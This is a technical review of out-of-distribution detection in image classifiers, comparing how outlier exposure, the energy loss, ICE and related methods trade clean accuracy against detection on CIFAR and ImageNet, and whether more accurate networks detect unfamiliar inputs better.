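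Sharing features between classification and outlier detection does not always reduce accuracy. Bitterwolf and colleagues trained a network with one set of outputs for the classes and a separate output for distinguishing normal images from outliers. The two tasks shared only the layers below these outputs. The network's accuracy was 95.28% on CIFAR-10 and 77.35% on CIFAR-100, compared with 95.16% and 77.16% for a plain classifier. These differences are too small to establish a gain, but they show no evident loss from learning both tasks in the same layers.

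### Gradients in opposite directions

In *Towards In-distribution Compatibility in Out-of-distribution Detection*, Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2022) attribute the loss of accuracy to three features of outlier training, which they call contradictory gradients, false likelihood and distribution shift.

The first concerns the direction in which each loss moves the logits. On a labelled image, cross-entropy raises the logit of the correct class and lowers all the others. On an outlier, the gradient of the uniform cross-entropy for logit k is q_k − 1/K. For outputs of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 this gives

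0.367, −0.133, −0.233

Gradient descent moves each logit against its gradient, so the first logit falls and the other two rise. Wu et al. print these gradients multiplied by K, which has the same effect as a larger λ. After one step of size 1, the outputs are about 0.58, 0.27 and 0.15. *AOE* (2026) derives the general rule that each such step brings the logits closer together, and calls the result over-softening.

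Wu and his co-authors object that the two smaller logits rise. Normal training raises only the correct class's logit, but here the logits of two wrong classes rise, which they argue makes the model more likely to misclassify the outlier as one of those classes. However, lowering the three logits by 0.600, 0.100 and 0 would produce the same probabilities without raising any of them. The sign of a single logit's gradient therefore affects the energy but not the predicted label.

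Opposing gradients also don't prove that anything has gone wrong. In the example with best outputs of 0.71, 0.14 and 0.14, the normal images push the car logit up with a force of 0.9 − 0.711 = 0.189, and the outliers push it down with a force of 0.5 × (0.711 − 0.333) = 0.189. The forces cancel, and the label is still correct. The loss reaches its compromise by balancing these gradients, so the derivation doesn't show that opposing gradients reduce accuracy on their own.

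They can do harm when they reach images for which they were not intended. The last layer computes logit k as w_k · z + b_k, where z is the image's feature vector, w_k the weights for class k and b_k a constant. A step of size η on an outlier with features z̃ changes the weights so that the logit of a normal image with features z moves by

−η λ (q_k − 1/K) (z · z̃)

The constants b_k also shift slightly. The product z · z̃ is large when the two feature vectors are long and point in similar directions. An outlier with features similar to those of cars thus lowers the car logit of real cars, and later training steps on labelled cars have to correct this. The correction succeeds with enough steps and separable features, but some error may remain if there are few steps, the batches are noisy or the features overlap.

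The energy loss creates a different conflict on normal images, where it raises every logit, including those of the wrong classes, which cross-entropy lowers. On outliers it lowers every logit, which Wu and his co-authors consider harmless. They analyse a simplified loss without margins, in which a wrong class k has a total gradient of (1 − λ) q_k on normal images, so its logit still falls when λ = 0.1. In the original loss with squared margins and the same λ, the gradient becomes negative, and the logit rises, only when the energy of a normal image exceeds m_in by more than 5. The conflict disappears once the energy is below m_in.

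The part of the energy loss that raises the energy of outliers may also be harmful. Ideally, a model would raise an outlier's energy by lowering all its logits equally. But Zhang and colleagues, who found the large losses of accuracy under noise, point out that the gradient for each logit is proportional to its softmax output. For outputs of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the top logit falls seven times as fast as the bottom one. The loss therefore also pushes outliers towards uncertain outputs, even though its optimum doesn't require this. Zhang and colleagues also prove a bound that links such uncertainty on outliers to errors on images from changed conditions.

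A comparison of training schedules supports the view that the path of optimisation matters. Wu and colleagues used the energy loss on CIFAR-10 and reached 95.88% accuracy with ten epochs of fine-tuning at a low learning rate, but 94.13% with 100 epochs of training from scratch. Both runs used the same loss function with the same ideal optimum, so the optimum cannot explain the 1.75-point gap. Fine-tuning does not always preserve accuracy, though, since Bitterwolf and colleagues also fine-tuned with the energy loss on CIFAR-10 and lost about a point.

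### Logits mistaken for likelihoods

A logit can rise as an image becomes less typical of its class. Suppose the network has one feature, and the features of two classes follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1 around −2 and 2. The correct logit for the second class is then 2z − 2. At the centre of that class, z = 2, the logit is 2. At z = 6 it is 10, although the density of the class there is about one 3,000th of its value at the centre. Judged by its logit, an outlier at z = 6 would look like a clearer member of the class than an image at the centre.

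Wu and colleagues call this false likelihood. The density of a class falls with the squared distance from its centre, while the logit keeps growing with distance from the boundary. The logit lacks a term in z², but this term is the same for both classes and cancels in the softmax, so the class probabilities are exactly right for normal images.

False likelihood therefore explains missed outliers well but lost accuracy poorly. It could still affect accuracy indirectly, because outliers with very high logits produce large gradients, but the experiments of Wu and colleagues show no sign of this. When they replaced the ordinary last layer with one based on distance from class centres and kept the energy loss, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 94.13% to 93.95%.

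### Outlier features among the normal ones

Training changes the network's features as well as its last layer. Outlier exposure moves an outlier's features towards the region where all classes are equally likely, which usually lies between the normal classes. Outliers that start far out on one side may have to pass through a normal class to get there. The last layer must then give confident outputs for the normal images and uncertain ones for outliers with almost the same features. Wu and colleagues call this distribution shift, although the term more often refers to a change in the data.

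A simulation in which points in a plane move with each training step illustrates the effect. Plots of a real network's features are consistent with the simulation. In these plots, the outliers crowd into the centre after outlier exposure, and the normal classes, which had formed compact clusters, become long and thin. The plots are at best weak evidence because they use t-SNE, a method that flattens many dimensions into two and can distort shapes and distances.

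This cause fits the gap in the theory better than the other two. The ideal learner chooses an output for each image separately, so outliers can't interfere with normal images. A real last layer receives only the features, so images with the same features get the same output. Mixing outliers with cars in the features would not by itself change the top class, because the formula for the best output also holds for features. Label accuracy falls if the last layer can't fit the mixture, as in the straight-line example, or if accommodating outliers pushes cars and trucks so close together that their features no longer distinguish them.

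### ICE, a loss designed to protect the normal classes

Wu and colleagues propose a method called In-distribution Compatible Outlier Exposure (ICE). It replaces the last layer with a learned centre m_k for each class and scores an image by its distance from each centre:

h_k(z) = −(z − m_k)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − m_k)

Σ is a learned covariance matrix, shared by all classes, that sets how much each direction counts. A score of 0 means that the image lies exactly at the centre, and all other scores are negative. The softmax of these scores gives the class probabilities, which the network learns with ordinary cross-entropy. Two further terms, both weighted by λ, use the outliers and the labels:

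- For a normal image, the loss is −h_y(z), which pulls its features towards the centre of the correct class.
- For an outlier, the loss is −log(1 − exp(max_k h_k(z̃))), which pushes its features away from the nearest centre.

An outlier's loss is 2.35 at a squared distance of 0.1 from the nearest centre but only 0.05 at a squared distance of 3, so the push fades quickly once the outlier has left the class. Outliers no longer have to move to the middle, and only the correct class attracts normal images. The value exp(max_k h_k) also serves as the detection score.

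On CIFAR-10, a wide residual network reached 95.11% accuracy with standard training. The same type of network reached 94.88% when trained from scratch with outlier exposure and 96.38% when trained from scratch with ICE for 100 epochs. ICE was also slightly better than outlier exposure at detecting unfamiliar images from CIFAR-100, with an AUROC of 95.13% against 94.79%.

The accuracy results are single values with no spread across runs, so the exact size of the 1.27-point gain is uncertain, though it is larger than the usual variation between runs on CIFAR-10. ICE was also trained on many more images than the standard network, since every batch combined 128 normal images with 256 from 80 Million Tiny Images, a large web collection. Wu and colleagues credit part of the gain to this extra information, so the comparison with standard training doesn't separate the benefit of a compatible loss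 from that of more data. The comparison with outlier exposure is fairer because both methods used the same outliers.

Wu and colleagues also tested parts of the method separately on CIFAR-10:

| Loss | Last layer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Energy | Ordinary | 94.13% |
| Energy | Distance from centres | 93.95% |
| Binary cross-entropy | Ordinary | 95.81% |
| ICE without the pull on normal images | Distance from centres | 90.44% |
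| ICE | Distance from centres | 96.38% |

Changing the loss to binary cross-entropy, with the last layer unchanged, accounts for 1.68 of the 2.25 points between the energy loss and ICE. The authors say this change removes the contradictory gradients but leaves the other two problems in place, so the result supports their first cause more strongly than the theory would suggest. Removing the pull towards the correct centre gave the worst result, which they attribute to distribution shift. But that change also removes the only term that keeps normal features near their centres while the outlier loss pushes features away, so it tests the balance of the method as much as any single cause.

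The advantage was less consistent on CIFAR-100. ICE raised accuracy from 76.01% to 77.74%, but its average FPR95 was 34.95%, worse than outlier exposure's 31.84%. Repeating the experiments exactly would be difficult because the creators of 80 Million Tiny Images withdrew the dataset after other researchers found offensive images in it.

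## How much clean accuracy is lost in image classification?

Unlike ICE, most methods that train on outliers lose some clean accuracy. The earliest measured loss was very small. Hendrycks and colleagues trained a wide residual network that mislabelled 5.16% of CIFAR-10 test images, and 5.27% after ten epochs of fine-tuning with outlier exposure (OE). With the threshold set to detect 95% of unfamiliar images, the false alarm rate on normal images fell from 34.9% to 9.5%. However, Hendrycks and colleagues had chosen the loss weight λ to keep the effect on accuracy negligible, so the result mainly confirms that such a λ exists for this network. In later experiments with other networks, outliers and training schedules, the change in accuracy ranged from a small gain to a loss of more than ten percentage points.

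### Accuracy before and after training on outliers

Three later studies compare a standard classifier with outlier-trained versions of the same architecture. Choi, Chung and Jeong (*Optimizing Three Critical Factors for Practical and Effective OOD Detection Fine-tuning*) fine-tuned a small residual network, ResNet-18, for ten epochs and averaged the results over eight random seeds. Their outliers were 30,000 images from TinyImages-300K, a collection of 300,000 small web images. Jiang, Cheng and colleagues (*DOS*, 2023) trained a densely connected network, DenseNet, from scratch for 100 epochs, with outliers from TinyImages-300K in one set of runs and from downsampled ImageNet in another. Yao, Han and colleagues (*Out-Of-Distribution Detection with Diversification (Provably)*, 2024) used downsampled ImageNet as outliers for the CIFAR datasets, and the other 800 ImageNet classes as outliers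 for a 200-class subset of ImageNet.

Each cell below gives clean accuracy, with AUROC in brackets. The AUROC of the standard network is that of its energy score.

| Study | Normal data | Standard | Outlier exposure | Energy loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choi and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 93.69 (91.55) | 93.12 (95.41) | 93.33 (96.81) |
| Yao and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 94.39 (94.39) | 94.12 (98.34) | 92.92 (98.93) |
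| Choi and colleagues | CIFAR-100 | 75.70 (79.78) | 73.86 (81.96) | 74.50 (86.07) |
| Yao and colleagues | CIFAR-100 | 74.05 (81.50) | 74.25 (94.93) | 72.39 (96.68) |
| Jiang and colleagues, web images | CIFAR-100 | 75.6 (81.9) | 74.4 (90.1) | 68.7 (92.3) |
| Jiang and colleagues, ImageNet images | CIFAR-100 | 75.6 (81.9) | 73.7 (97.3) | 72.7 (98.2) |
| Yao and colleagues | ImageNet, 200 classes | 85.81 (86.33) | 85.52 (89.05) | 84.94 (88.22) |

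Outlier exposure changed accuracy by +0.2 to −1.9 points, and the energy loss lowered it by 0.4 to 6.9 points. The energy loss lowered accuracy more than outlier exposure did in five of the seven rows. In the two rows from Choi and his co-authors, it lowered accuracy less and also detected more out-of-distribution inputs, so the choice of loss alone does not determine how much accuracy is lost.

The smallest differences, such as the 0.2-point gain on CIFAR-100, mean little, since that gain is only 20 of 10,000 test images. The 0.57-point loss that Choi and colleagues found on CIFAR-10 is more reliable, because their related methods varied by only about 0.1 points across eight seeds. However, their baseline was rather weak, since Wang and colleagues reached 95.45% with the same architecture, and an undertrained baseline can make the loss look smaller than it is.

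CIFAR-10 classifiers make few errors, so losing about one point of accuracy can be a large relative increase in mistakes. When Wang and colleagues used outlier exposure, accuracy fell by 1.29 points and the error rate rose from 4.55% to 5.84%, which is 28% more mistakes on ordinary images.

### How the loss grows with λ

Choi and colleagues also varied λ, with and without a method they call self-knowledge distillation. This method keeps a frozen copy of the standard classifier and adds a loss that trains the new network to match the copy's probabilities on normal images. Both networks divide their logits by 4 before the softmax, which makes the probabilities less extreme and preserves more information about the less likely classes.

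| λ | CIFAR-10, OE alone | CIFAR-10, with distillation | CIFAR-100, OE alone | CIFAR-100, with distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 93.12 (95.41) | 93.73 (94.28) | 73.86 (81.96) | 75.55 (80.16) |
| 1 | | 93.71 (95.47) | | 75.43 (81.99) |
| 3 | | 93.54 (96.37) | | 74.81 (84.15) |
| 5 | 92.49 (95.81) | 93.39 (96.47) | 72.20 (82.88) | 74.20 (84.56) |
| 10 | | 92.90 (96.34) | | 73.10 (84.58) |

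Without distillation, raising λ from 0.5 to 5 on CIFAR-100 lowered accuracy by another 1.66 points and raised AUROC by only 0.92 points. With distillation, the first increases in λ reduced accuracy only slightly, but raising it from 5 to 10 lowered CIFAR-100 accuracy by 1.10 points and barely changed AUROC. On CIFAR-10, that last increase lowered both accuracy and AUROC.

In the table, plain outlier exposure with λ = 0.5 and distillation with λ = 1 detect outliers almost equally well on CIFAR-100, with AUROCs of 81.96% and 81.99%. Compared with the standard network's accuracy of 75.70%, plain outlier exposure lost 1.84 points and distillation lost 0.27. On CIFAR-10, with the same settings, plain outlier exposure lost 0.57 points and distillation lost none. Most of the accuracy loss from plain outlier exposure was therefore unnecessary for that level of detection. Distillation can raise accuracy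 by itself, so the fairest baseline would be a standard network trained with distillation and no outliers.

The full method also selects which outliers to use and adds a loss that pushes them away from normal images in the feature space. Choi and colleagues say that the combination improves both detection and accuracy. That holds on CIFAR-10, where accuracy was 93.38%, but on CIFAR-100 accuracy was 73.13%, slightly below the 73.86% of plain outlier exposure. The full method, which used λ = 5, did reach a much higher AUROC of 85.59%.

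### Fine-tuning or training from scratch

Studies disagree on whether it is better to train with outliers from scratch or to fine-tune with them. Hendrycks and colleagues found that training from scratch was better on every measure. The error rate on CIFAR-10 was 4.26%, compared with 5.16% for the standard network, and false alarms fell further, to 6.15%. Choi and colleagues found the reverse. When they used outlier exposure from scratch, accuracy fell by 3.57 points to 90.12% on CIFAR-10 and by 9.23 points to 66.47% on CIFAR-100. Training from scratch with the energy loss did about as badly.

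The number of outliers is one plausible reason. Hendrycks and his co-authors drew outliers from a collection of 80 million images, so their network kept training on new ones. Choi and his co-authors used 30,000, and a network trained repeatedly on the same images can memorise them instead of learning features that would also help with classification.

Their results for diverseMix, a method from Yao and colleagues that blends pairs of outliers, help to separate the number of outliers from the schedule:

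| Training with diverseMix | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| From scratch, 30,000 outliers | 92.95 (96.17) | 72.49 (83.09) |
| From scratch, 300,000 outliers | 93.89 (96.72) | 73.63 (84.71) |
| Fine-tuning | 93.68 (95.39) | 75.79 (82.49) |

Using more outliers improved both accuracy and detection. Compared with training from scratch on 30,000 outliers, fine-tuning recovered more accuracy on CIFAR-100 and slightly less on CIFAR-10, but its AUROC was 0.6 to 0.8 points lower. Fine-tuning makes small changes to weights that already classify well, so it looks like the safer choice when outliers are scarce. This agrees with Wu and colleagues, who found an advantage for fine-tuning with the energy loss. Training from scratch can be better when outliers are plentiful and varied.

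### More classes and rarer classes

CIFAR-100 classifiers usually lose more accuracy than CIFAR-10 classifiers. Choi and colleagues found that outlier exposure and the energy loss each lowered accuracy by about three times as many percentage points on CIFAR-100 as on CIFAR-10. But the standard network also made about four times as many errors on CIFAR-100, so outlier exposure increased errors by nearly the same proportion on both datasets, 9% on CIFAR-10 and 8% on CIFAR-100.

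The number of classes is also a poor predictor of lost accuracy on its own. Yao and colleagues found that training with the energy loss reduced accuracy by 0.87 points with 200 ImageNet classes, less than with the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 (1.66) or the ten of CIFAR-10 (1.47). The ImageNet images were larger and the outliers came from ImageNet itself, so the number of classes was not the only difference.

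Unequal class sizes have a clearer effect. Choi and colleagues tested a long-tailed version of CIFAR-10, in which some classes have many training images and others few. Standard training reached 73.28% accuracy, and fine-tuning with outlier exposure lowered this to 69.73%. The loss of 3.55 points is about six times the loss on the balanced version, though an ideal learner would still lose no accuracy here.

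To find the cause, they added up the negative energy of all test images that the network assigned to each class. The sum for the two most common classes was about 2.9 times that for the two rarest before outlier exposure, and about 11 times afterwards. Outlier exposure generally lowered the logits, but it lowered those of the rare classes proportionally more, and the network assigned fewer images to them. Distillation reduced the ratio to about 5.4 and raised accuracy to 74.79%, above that of the standard network.

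Distillation improved out-of-distribution detection in the same test. Outlier exposure alone lowered the average negative energy of normal images by 5.35 and that of unfamiliar textures by 3.71, so the gap shrank from 2.66 to 1.02. With distillation added, the negative energy of normal images fell less and the gap grew to 3.78. AUROC on the textures was 65.74% for the standard network, 73.44% with outlier exposure and 79.40% with both.

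Accuracy on rare classes does not always fall. On the same long-tailed data, fine-tuning with the energy loss raised accuracy to 74.77%. Outlier exposure reached 72.85% when used to train from scratch, which did less damage here than using it for fine-tuning.

### Which outliers the network sees

Jiang and colleagues provide the widest comparison of outliers. All the networks below have the same architecture and learned the 100 classes of CIFAR-100. The number in brackets is now FPR95, the share of unfamiliar images accepted, so lower is better.

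| Training | Web images | ImageNet images |
|---|---|---|
| Outlier exposure | 74.4 (47.1) | 73.7 (10.0) |
| Energy loss, random outliers | 68.7 (37.7) | 72.7 (9.4) |
| Energy loss, outliers chosen by POEM | 63.4 (55.7) | 72.4 (6.9) |
| Extra class, random outliers | 75.1 (39.9) | 74.9 (7.6) |
| Extra class, hardest outliers | 74.6 (50.2) | 74.8 (8.0) |
| Extra class, diverse outliers (DOS) | 75.5 (24.4) | 74.1 (3.2) |

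The standard network had an accuracy of 75.6%. Training with the energy loss lowered accuracy by 6.9 points with one set of outliers, but by only 2.9 when that set alone was changed. POEM, a method that samples informative outliers, lost 12.2 points with one set and 3.2 with the other. A single figure for the accuracy lost by using the energy loss is therefore of little use unless the outlier set is also given. The worst results may also be partly due to the set-up, since Jiang and his co-authors trained every method from scratch with its default parameters, whereas Liu and colleagues had proposed the energy loss for fine-tuning.

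At each training step, diverse outlier sampling (DOS) scales the feature vectors of a group of candidate outliers to the same length and sorts them into clusters. From each cluster, it takes the outlier with the lowest predicted probability of being "unknown", so the network trains on outliers that are both difficult and varied. Picking only the most difficult outliers tends to produce many similar images. In a preliminary test with six clusters, that method took nearly twice as many outliers from one cluster as from another.

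Diverse outliers clearly improved detection, but their effect on accuracy was less consistent. Compared with random outliers and the same extra class, DOS gained 0.4 points of accuracy with web images and lost 0.8 with ImageNet images. Jiang and colleagues describe the accuracy as comparable, which is fair, but their results don't show that diverse outliers protect it.

Some of the detection gains may also be specific to the test. A network trained by outlier exposure with ImageNet outliers accepted 0.0% of the images in two test sets of resized photographs. Those outliers had been downsampled too, so the network may have learned to recognise traces of resizing as well as unfamiliar content.

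Yao and colleagues give a theoretical reason for preferring diverse outliers. Many detectors can separate the normal images perfectly from the training outliers, but some of these would fail on other unfamiliar images. The upper bound on a detector's error depends partly on the worst such failure. Adding new kinds of outliers rules out some of these detectors, so the worst case can improve but can't get worse. This can lower the bound, but it doesn't guarantee a lower error in practice. The theorem also covers only the decision between normal and unfamiliar images and doesn't involve class labels, so it can't be used to predict clean accuracy.

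DiverseMix creates each new outlier by taking a weighted average of two existing ones, with more weight on the one that the current network scores as more normal. With the energy loss, this raised accuracy from 92.92% to 94.16% on CIFAR-10, from 72.39% to 74.60% on CIFAR-100 and from 84.94% to 85.95% on the 200 ImageNet classes. It also improved detection. Blending recovered most of the lost accuracy on CIFAR-10 and all of it on the other two datasets.

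Choi and colleagues measured an outlier's difficulty by the maximum softmax probability (MSP) that the standard network gives it. Training on more difficult outliers generally improved detection but lowered accuracy, with a sharp drop for the most difficult ones. They therefore chose outliers that were hard but not the hardest. The sharp drop probably occurs because some of the most difficult images actually show a known class.

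### What a post-hoc detector gives up

A developer can avoid losing accuracy by computing the out-of-distribution score from an already trained network, as long as the labels come from the unmodified computation. In tests by Choi and colleagues, ReAct, which clips activations, raised AUROC on CIFAR-100 from 79.78% to 80.90%, but the accuracy they list for it is 74.79%, almost a percentage point below the standard network. A system that kept the original labels would get the same detection without that loss, but it would have to run the last layer twice.

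Post-hoc scores avoid this loss of accuracy but detect unfamiliar images less well, by an amount that depends on the data. On CIFAR-10, the best post-hoc score in that study had an AUROC of 91.67%, against 95.41% for outlier exposure and 96.81% for the energy loss. On CIFAR-100, outlier exposure was only about one point better than the post-hoc method ReAct. Among the detectors that Jiang and colleagues tested on CIFAR-100, the post-hoc method DICE accepted 49.7% of unfamiliar images, and outlier exposure with web images accepted 47.1%. So small an improvement would rarely justify losing 1.2 points of accuracy. DOS offered a far better trade-off, accepting 24.4% with almost no loss of accuracy.

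Yao and colleagues compared outlier exposure with ODIN, a post-hoc detector that needs no retraining, on 200 ImageNet classes. They found that the better method depended on the kind of unfamiliar image. When the images resembled the normal classes, outlier exposure wrongly accepted 59.1% of them and ODIN 69.1%. When the images were less similar, outlier exposure accepted 55.0% and ODIN 50.9%. Wang and colleagues also found that outlier exposure struggles on large benchmarks, although it is nearly perfect on small ones. They attribute its success on small benchmarks to training outliers that lie close to the test images in feature space. Outliers that cover everything unlike a large dataset are difficult to find.

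Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP, a large model pretrained on images and their captions, to recognise ten ImageNet classes, with the other 990 as outliers. Fine-tuned without outliers, the model accepted 23.4% of unfamiliar images with the MSP and 9.5% with ODIN. Outlier exposure lowered this to 4.1% and DOS to 3.4%, but the energy loss, at 10.0%, was no better than ODIN. Jiang and colleagues did not report clean accuracy for this comparison, so it is unknown whether these methods reduced it. With only ten classes to distinguish, such a model would probably lose little accuracy anyway.

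### The limit set by fixed features

A post-hoc detector works with the features the classifier learned to tell its own classes apart. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue that these features often lack the information needed to detect out-of-distribution inputs. They trained a small network on airplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. The training had not required the network to distinguish cats from dogs, and their features overlapped. A detector based on distance to the known classes had an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than chance.

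To measure this limit on a larger scale, they used two residual networks and two vision transformers, all trained on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. For each network and each set of unfamiliar images, they trained a linear classifier, which they call an oracle, to separate the features of normal images from those of unfamiliar ones, then tested it on held-out images. A real detector can't be trained this way, because nobody can supply examples of the unfamiliar images in advance. Even with those examples, the oracle could not fully separate the two groups on the difficult sets.

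Li and colleagues treat the oracle's remaining error as irreducible for any detector that uses the same features. This error shrinks slowly as models grow. For the largest model they tested, a version of the vision transformer DINOv2 pretrained on internet-scale data, it was still over 5% on a difficult set of new classes. This means the oracle scored the normal image as more anomalous in more than one in 20 pairs of a normal and an unfamiliar image.

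"Irreducible" is a little too strong. The best possible score for a feature vector z is the ratio of its density among unfamiliar images to its density among normal ones, and a linear classifier cannot always represent that ratio. If normal images lie at −1 and 1 on a single feature and unfamiliar ones at 0, no linear score does better than chance, but the distance from 0 separates them perfectly. Li and colleagues therefore call the oracle a proxy for the best possible detector. A detector that uses earlier layers also has information that the oracle lacks. The basic limit still holds because no score can separate images with identical features.

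Real detectors perform much worse than the oracle because they lack information about which features matter. Li and colleagues raised a distance-based detector's AUROC by more than ten points on average by keeping only the directions in feature space that worked best for the unfamiliar images being tested. But directions chosen for one set of unfamiliar images made detection worse on others, so a developer can't choose the directions in advance.

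Retraining can add the missing features, which is the main argument for accepting some loss of accuracy. It works only to the extent that the outliers used in training teach the network the right features. In another test, Li and colleagues trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of an "unknown" class. It recognised bottles and cans as unknown but often failed on hamsters and mice, which look more like porcupines than cups.

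### The losses that comparable experiments support

In matched comparisons, outlier exposure changed clean accuracy by between +0.9 and −1.3 points on CIFAR-10 and between +0.2 and −1.9 points on CIFAR-100. The one result for 200 ImageNet classes is a loss of 0.3 points. These ranges exclude results on long-tailed data. They also exclude the runs at λ = 5, which lost up to 3.5 points, and the runs from scratch with only 30,000 outliers, which lost 3.6 and 9.2 points.

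The energy loss has a less predictable effect on clean accuracy, ranging from a gain of 0.8 points to a drop of 1.5 on CIFAR-10, and from a drop of 1.2 to 6.9 points on CIFAR-100. These ranges cover randomly chosen outliers with the same exclusions, and include the earlier results of Wu and colleagues and Bitterwolf and colleagues. On the 200 ImageNet classes, accuracy dropped by 0.9 points. Distillation or blended outliers reduced the drop to about 0.3 points or less in the experiments that tested them at moderate settings.

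None of these comparisons covers the full 1,000 classes of ImageNet. For a smaller, balanced classifier, fine-tuning with outlier exposure at λ = 0.5 will probably reduce clean accuracy by 0.1 to 2 percentage points.

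## Does a more accurate model detect unfamiliar inputs better?

Training on outliers often reduces clean accuracy somewhat, but many researchers have assumed that raising accuracy improves detection. In *Open-Set Recognition: A Good Closed-Set Classifier is All You Need?* (2022), Vaze, Han and colleagues found a significant correlation between a network's accuracy on its known classes and how well it recognises images of new ones. In *A framework for benchmarking class-out-of-distribution detection and its application to ImageNet* (2023), Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv found a similar correlation across many pretrained networks, using the MSP as the detection score.

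The claim is plausible because features that separate the known classes well may also separate them from new ones. But Krumpl and colleagues point out that both studies compared networks with different architectures and tested only a few detectors. A larger network might be both more accurate and better at detection without one causing the other.

### Fifty-six versions of one network

To remove that ambiguity, Krumpl and colleagues compared 56 ResNet-50 networks that had all learned the 1,000 ImageNet classes and differed only in their training. The baseline used the original ResNet-50 recipe and reached 76.19% accuracy. The others used data augmentation, contrastive learning, adversarial training or newer recipes that combine several techniques, and one kept random, untrained filters. Nobody had tuned any of them for detection.

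They tested each network with 21 post-hoc detectors on eight sets of unfamiliar images. The sets ranged from classes similar to ImageNet's to textures, photographs of plants and animals, handwritten digits, and synthetic images that imitate faults such as a broken sensor. They retuned any adjustable detector settings for each network on separate validation images, so settings tuned for a different network can't explain a poor result.

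Among networks no more accurate than the baseline, the more accurate ones tended to detect unfamiliar inputs better, with a Spearman correlation (a correlation between rankings) of 0.38. About half of the 29 networks below the baseline came from adversarial training, which lowers clean accuracy, so this trend is mainly due to detection recovering as that training becomes milder. Among networks at least as accurate as the baseline, the correlation was −0.082. Across all networks it was 0.04, and reporting only that figure would have hidden both trends.

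A correlation of −0.082 is very weak. Its square is less than 0.01, so accuracy accounts for less than 1% of the variation in the detection ranks. The p-value was far below 0.001, but that is little indication of the effect's size, because even a tiny correlation is statistically significant with 4,536 results (27 networks at or above the baseline, 21 detectors and eight test sets). The results also aren't independent, since they share networks and images.

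### The recipe matters more than the accuracy

The weak correlation doesn't mean that detection hardly changed. Some recipes reduced it a lot:

| Training | Clean accuracy | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Stylised copies of ImageNet only | 60.22% | 84.65% |
| Standard | 75.90% | 88.90% |
| Supervised contrastive learning | 77.37% | 79.02% |
| MixUp | 77.55% | 84.13% |
| AugMix | 77.63% | 89.72% |
| CutMix | 78.62% | 79.65% |
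| TorchVision 2 | 80.92% | 74.33% |

Each AUROC is an average over all detectors and test sets. The standard network in the table is the one from the adversarial series with an attack strength of zero. TorchVision 2, a modern training recipe, produced the most accurate network in the study and one of the worst at detecting unfamiliar inputs. The network trained on stylised images made twice as many classification errors as the TorchVision 2 network, but its AUROC was ten points higher.

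AugMix, MixUp and supervised contrastive learning reached almost the same accuracy, but their AUROCs differ by up to 10.7 points. A developer who knew only that a network was 77.5% accurate could therefore predict very little about how well it detects unfamiliar inputs.

Averaging each network's AUROC over detectors and test sets removes much of the variation unrelated to accuracy. For the 26 networks above the baseline, the correlation between average AUROC and accuracy is about −0.54, far stronger than the −0.082 found without averaging. Most of this correlation comes from a difference between two groups. The 15 networks that used augmentation averaged 77.3% accuracy and an AUROC of 87.5%, while the ten that used newer combined recipes averaged 79.7% and 81.7%. Within these groups, the correlations are only −0.07 and −0.16. The newer recipes raised accuracy and worsened detection, but there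 is little sign that the higher accuracy caused the worse detection.

### How MixUp and CutMix change the scores

MixUp trains a network on blends of two images and blends their labels in the same proportion. CutMix pastes a rectangle from one image into another and weights the two labels by the area each image covers. Both often improve accuracy by discouraging the network from relying on a few details.

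MixUp also changes how large the logits need to be. Suppose it blends 70% of a car image with 30% of a road image. The cross-entropy is lowest when the network gives car a probability of 0.7 and road 0.3, which requires a gap of ln(0.7/0.3), or 0.85, between their logits. With an ordinary label, car has a target of 1, so every increase in the gap lowers the loss. Training with MixUp therefore does much less to encourage very large logits. This doesn't determine the logits of unblended test images, but it makes training less likely to push them to values that stand out.

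Krumpl and colleagues report that training with MixUp, CutMix or the TorchVision 2 recipe compresses the feature space, leaves more activations at or near zero, and narrows the spread of the largest logits. The scores of normal and unfamiliar images then overlap more. Detectors that rely on the size of logits or activations decline most. For example, a recipe that changes which activations are unusual also changes what ReAct clips. ReAct and SCALE declined clearly more than the baseline, while GRAM, which compares statistics from many layers with those of the training images, hardly declined.

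Calibration error, the average gap between a network's confidence and its accuracy, fits part of this explanation. It was 3.6% for the baseline and 41.3% for TorchVision 2. Because TorchVision 2 has 81% accuracy, it can be overconfident by at most 19 points on average, so most of its calibration error must come from too little confidence. The only other network with a calibration error above 40% had the fourth-lowest AUROC of the 56, at 75.69%. However, supervised contrastive learning also led to poor detection with a calibration error of only 6.5%, so low confidence can't be the whole cause.

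Wang and colleagues tested MixUp more directly by adding it to otherwise standard training on CIFAR-10. Accuracy rose slightly, from 95.45% to 95.81%, averaged over five runs. The AUROC on six other image datasets fell from 94.53% to 83.48% with the energy score and from 93.41% to 87.82% with the MSP, which made the MSP the better score. This fits the explanation, because energy depends on the size of the logits and the MSP only on their differences.

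MixUp didn't hurt detection in separate tests where Wang and colleagues trained networks on some classes and measured how well they detected others, mostly from the same or a closely related collection. The energy score's average AUROC was 90.34% without MixUp and 90.59% with it. On ImageNet, however, Krumpl and colleagues found the same rise and fall even for unfamiliar classes close to the normal ones. Smaller logits may therefore matter less on small datasets when the unfamiliar images look much like the normal ones, but the two experiments differ in too many ways to settle this.

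### When a detector mostly measures difficulty

A detector can also seem to improve with accuracy because it confuses difficult normal images with unfamiliar ones. Krumpl and colleagues applied their three-way split of the AUROC to all 21 detectors to separate the two explanations. They highlight the MSP, KNN and GRAM. The MSP uses only the network's output. KNN measures the distance between an image's features and its nearest neighbours in the training set. GRAM uses statistics from both shallow and deep layers.

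| AUROC | MSP | KNN | GRAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctly labelled against unfamiliar images | 90.72% | 89.13% | 89.67% |
| Wrongly labelled against unfamiliar images | 67.70% | 83.96% | 89.66% |
| Correctly against wrongly labelled images | 84.75% | 63.15% | 50.03% |

All three scores distinguish unfamiliar images from correctly labelled normal ones about equally well. The MSP is much worse at distinguishing unfamiliar images from normal images that the network mislabelled, because it gives both low values. GRAM doesn't separate mislabelled normal images from correctly labelled ones. Its AUROC for finding the network's mistakes is no better than chance, so a developer who wants to catch wrong labels on normal images would need another score.

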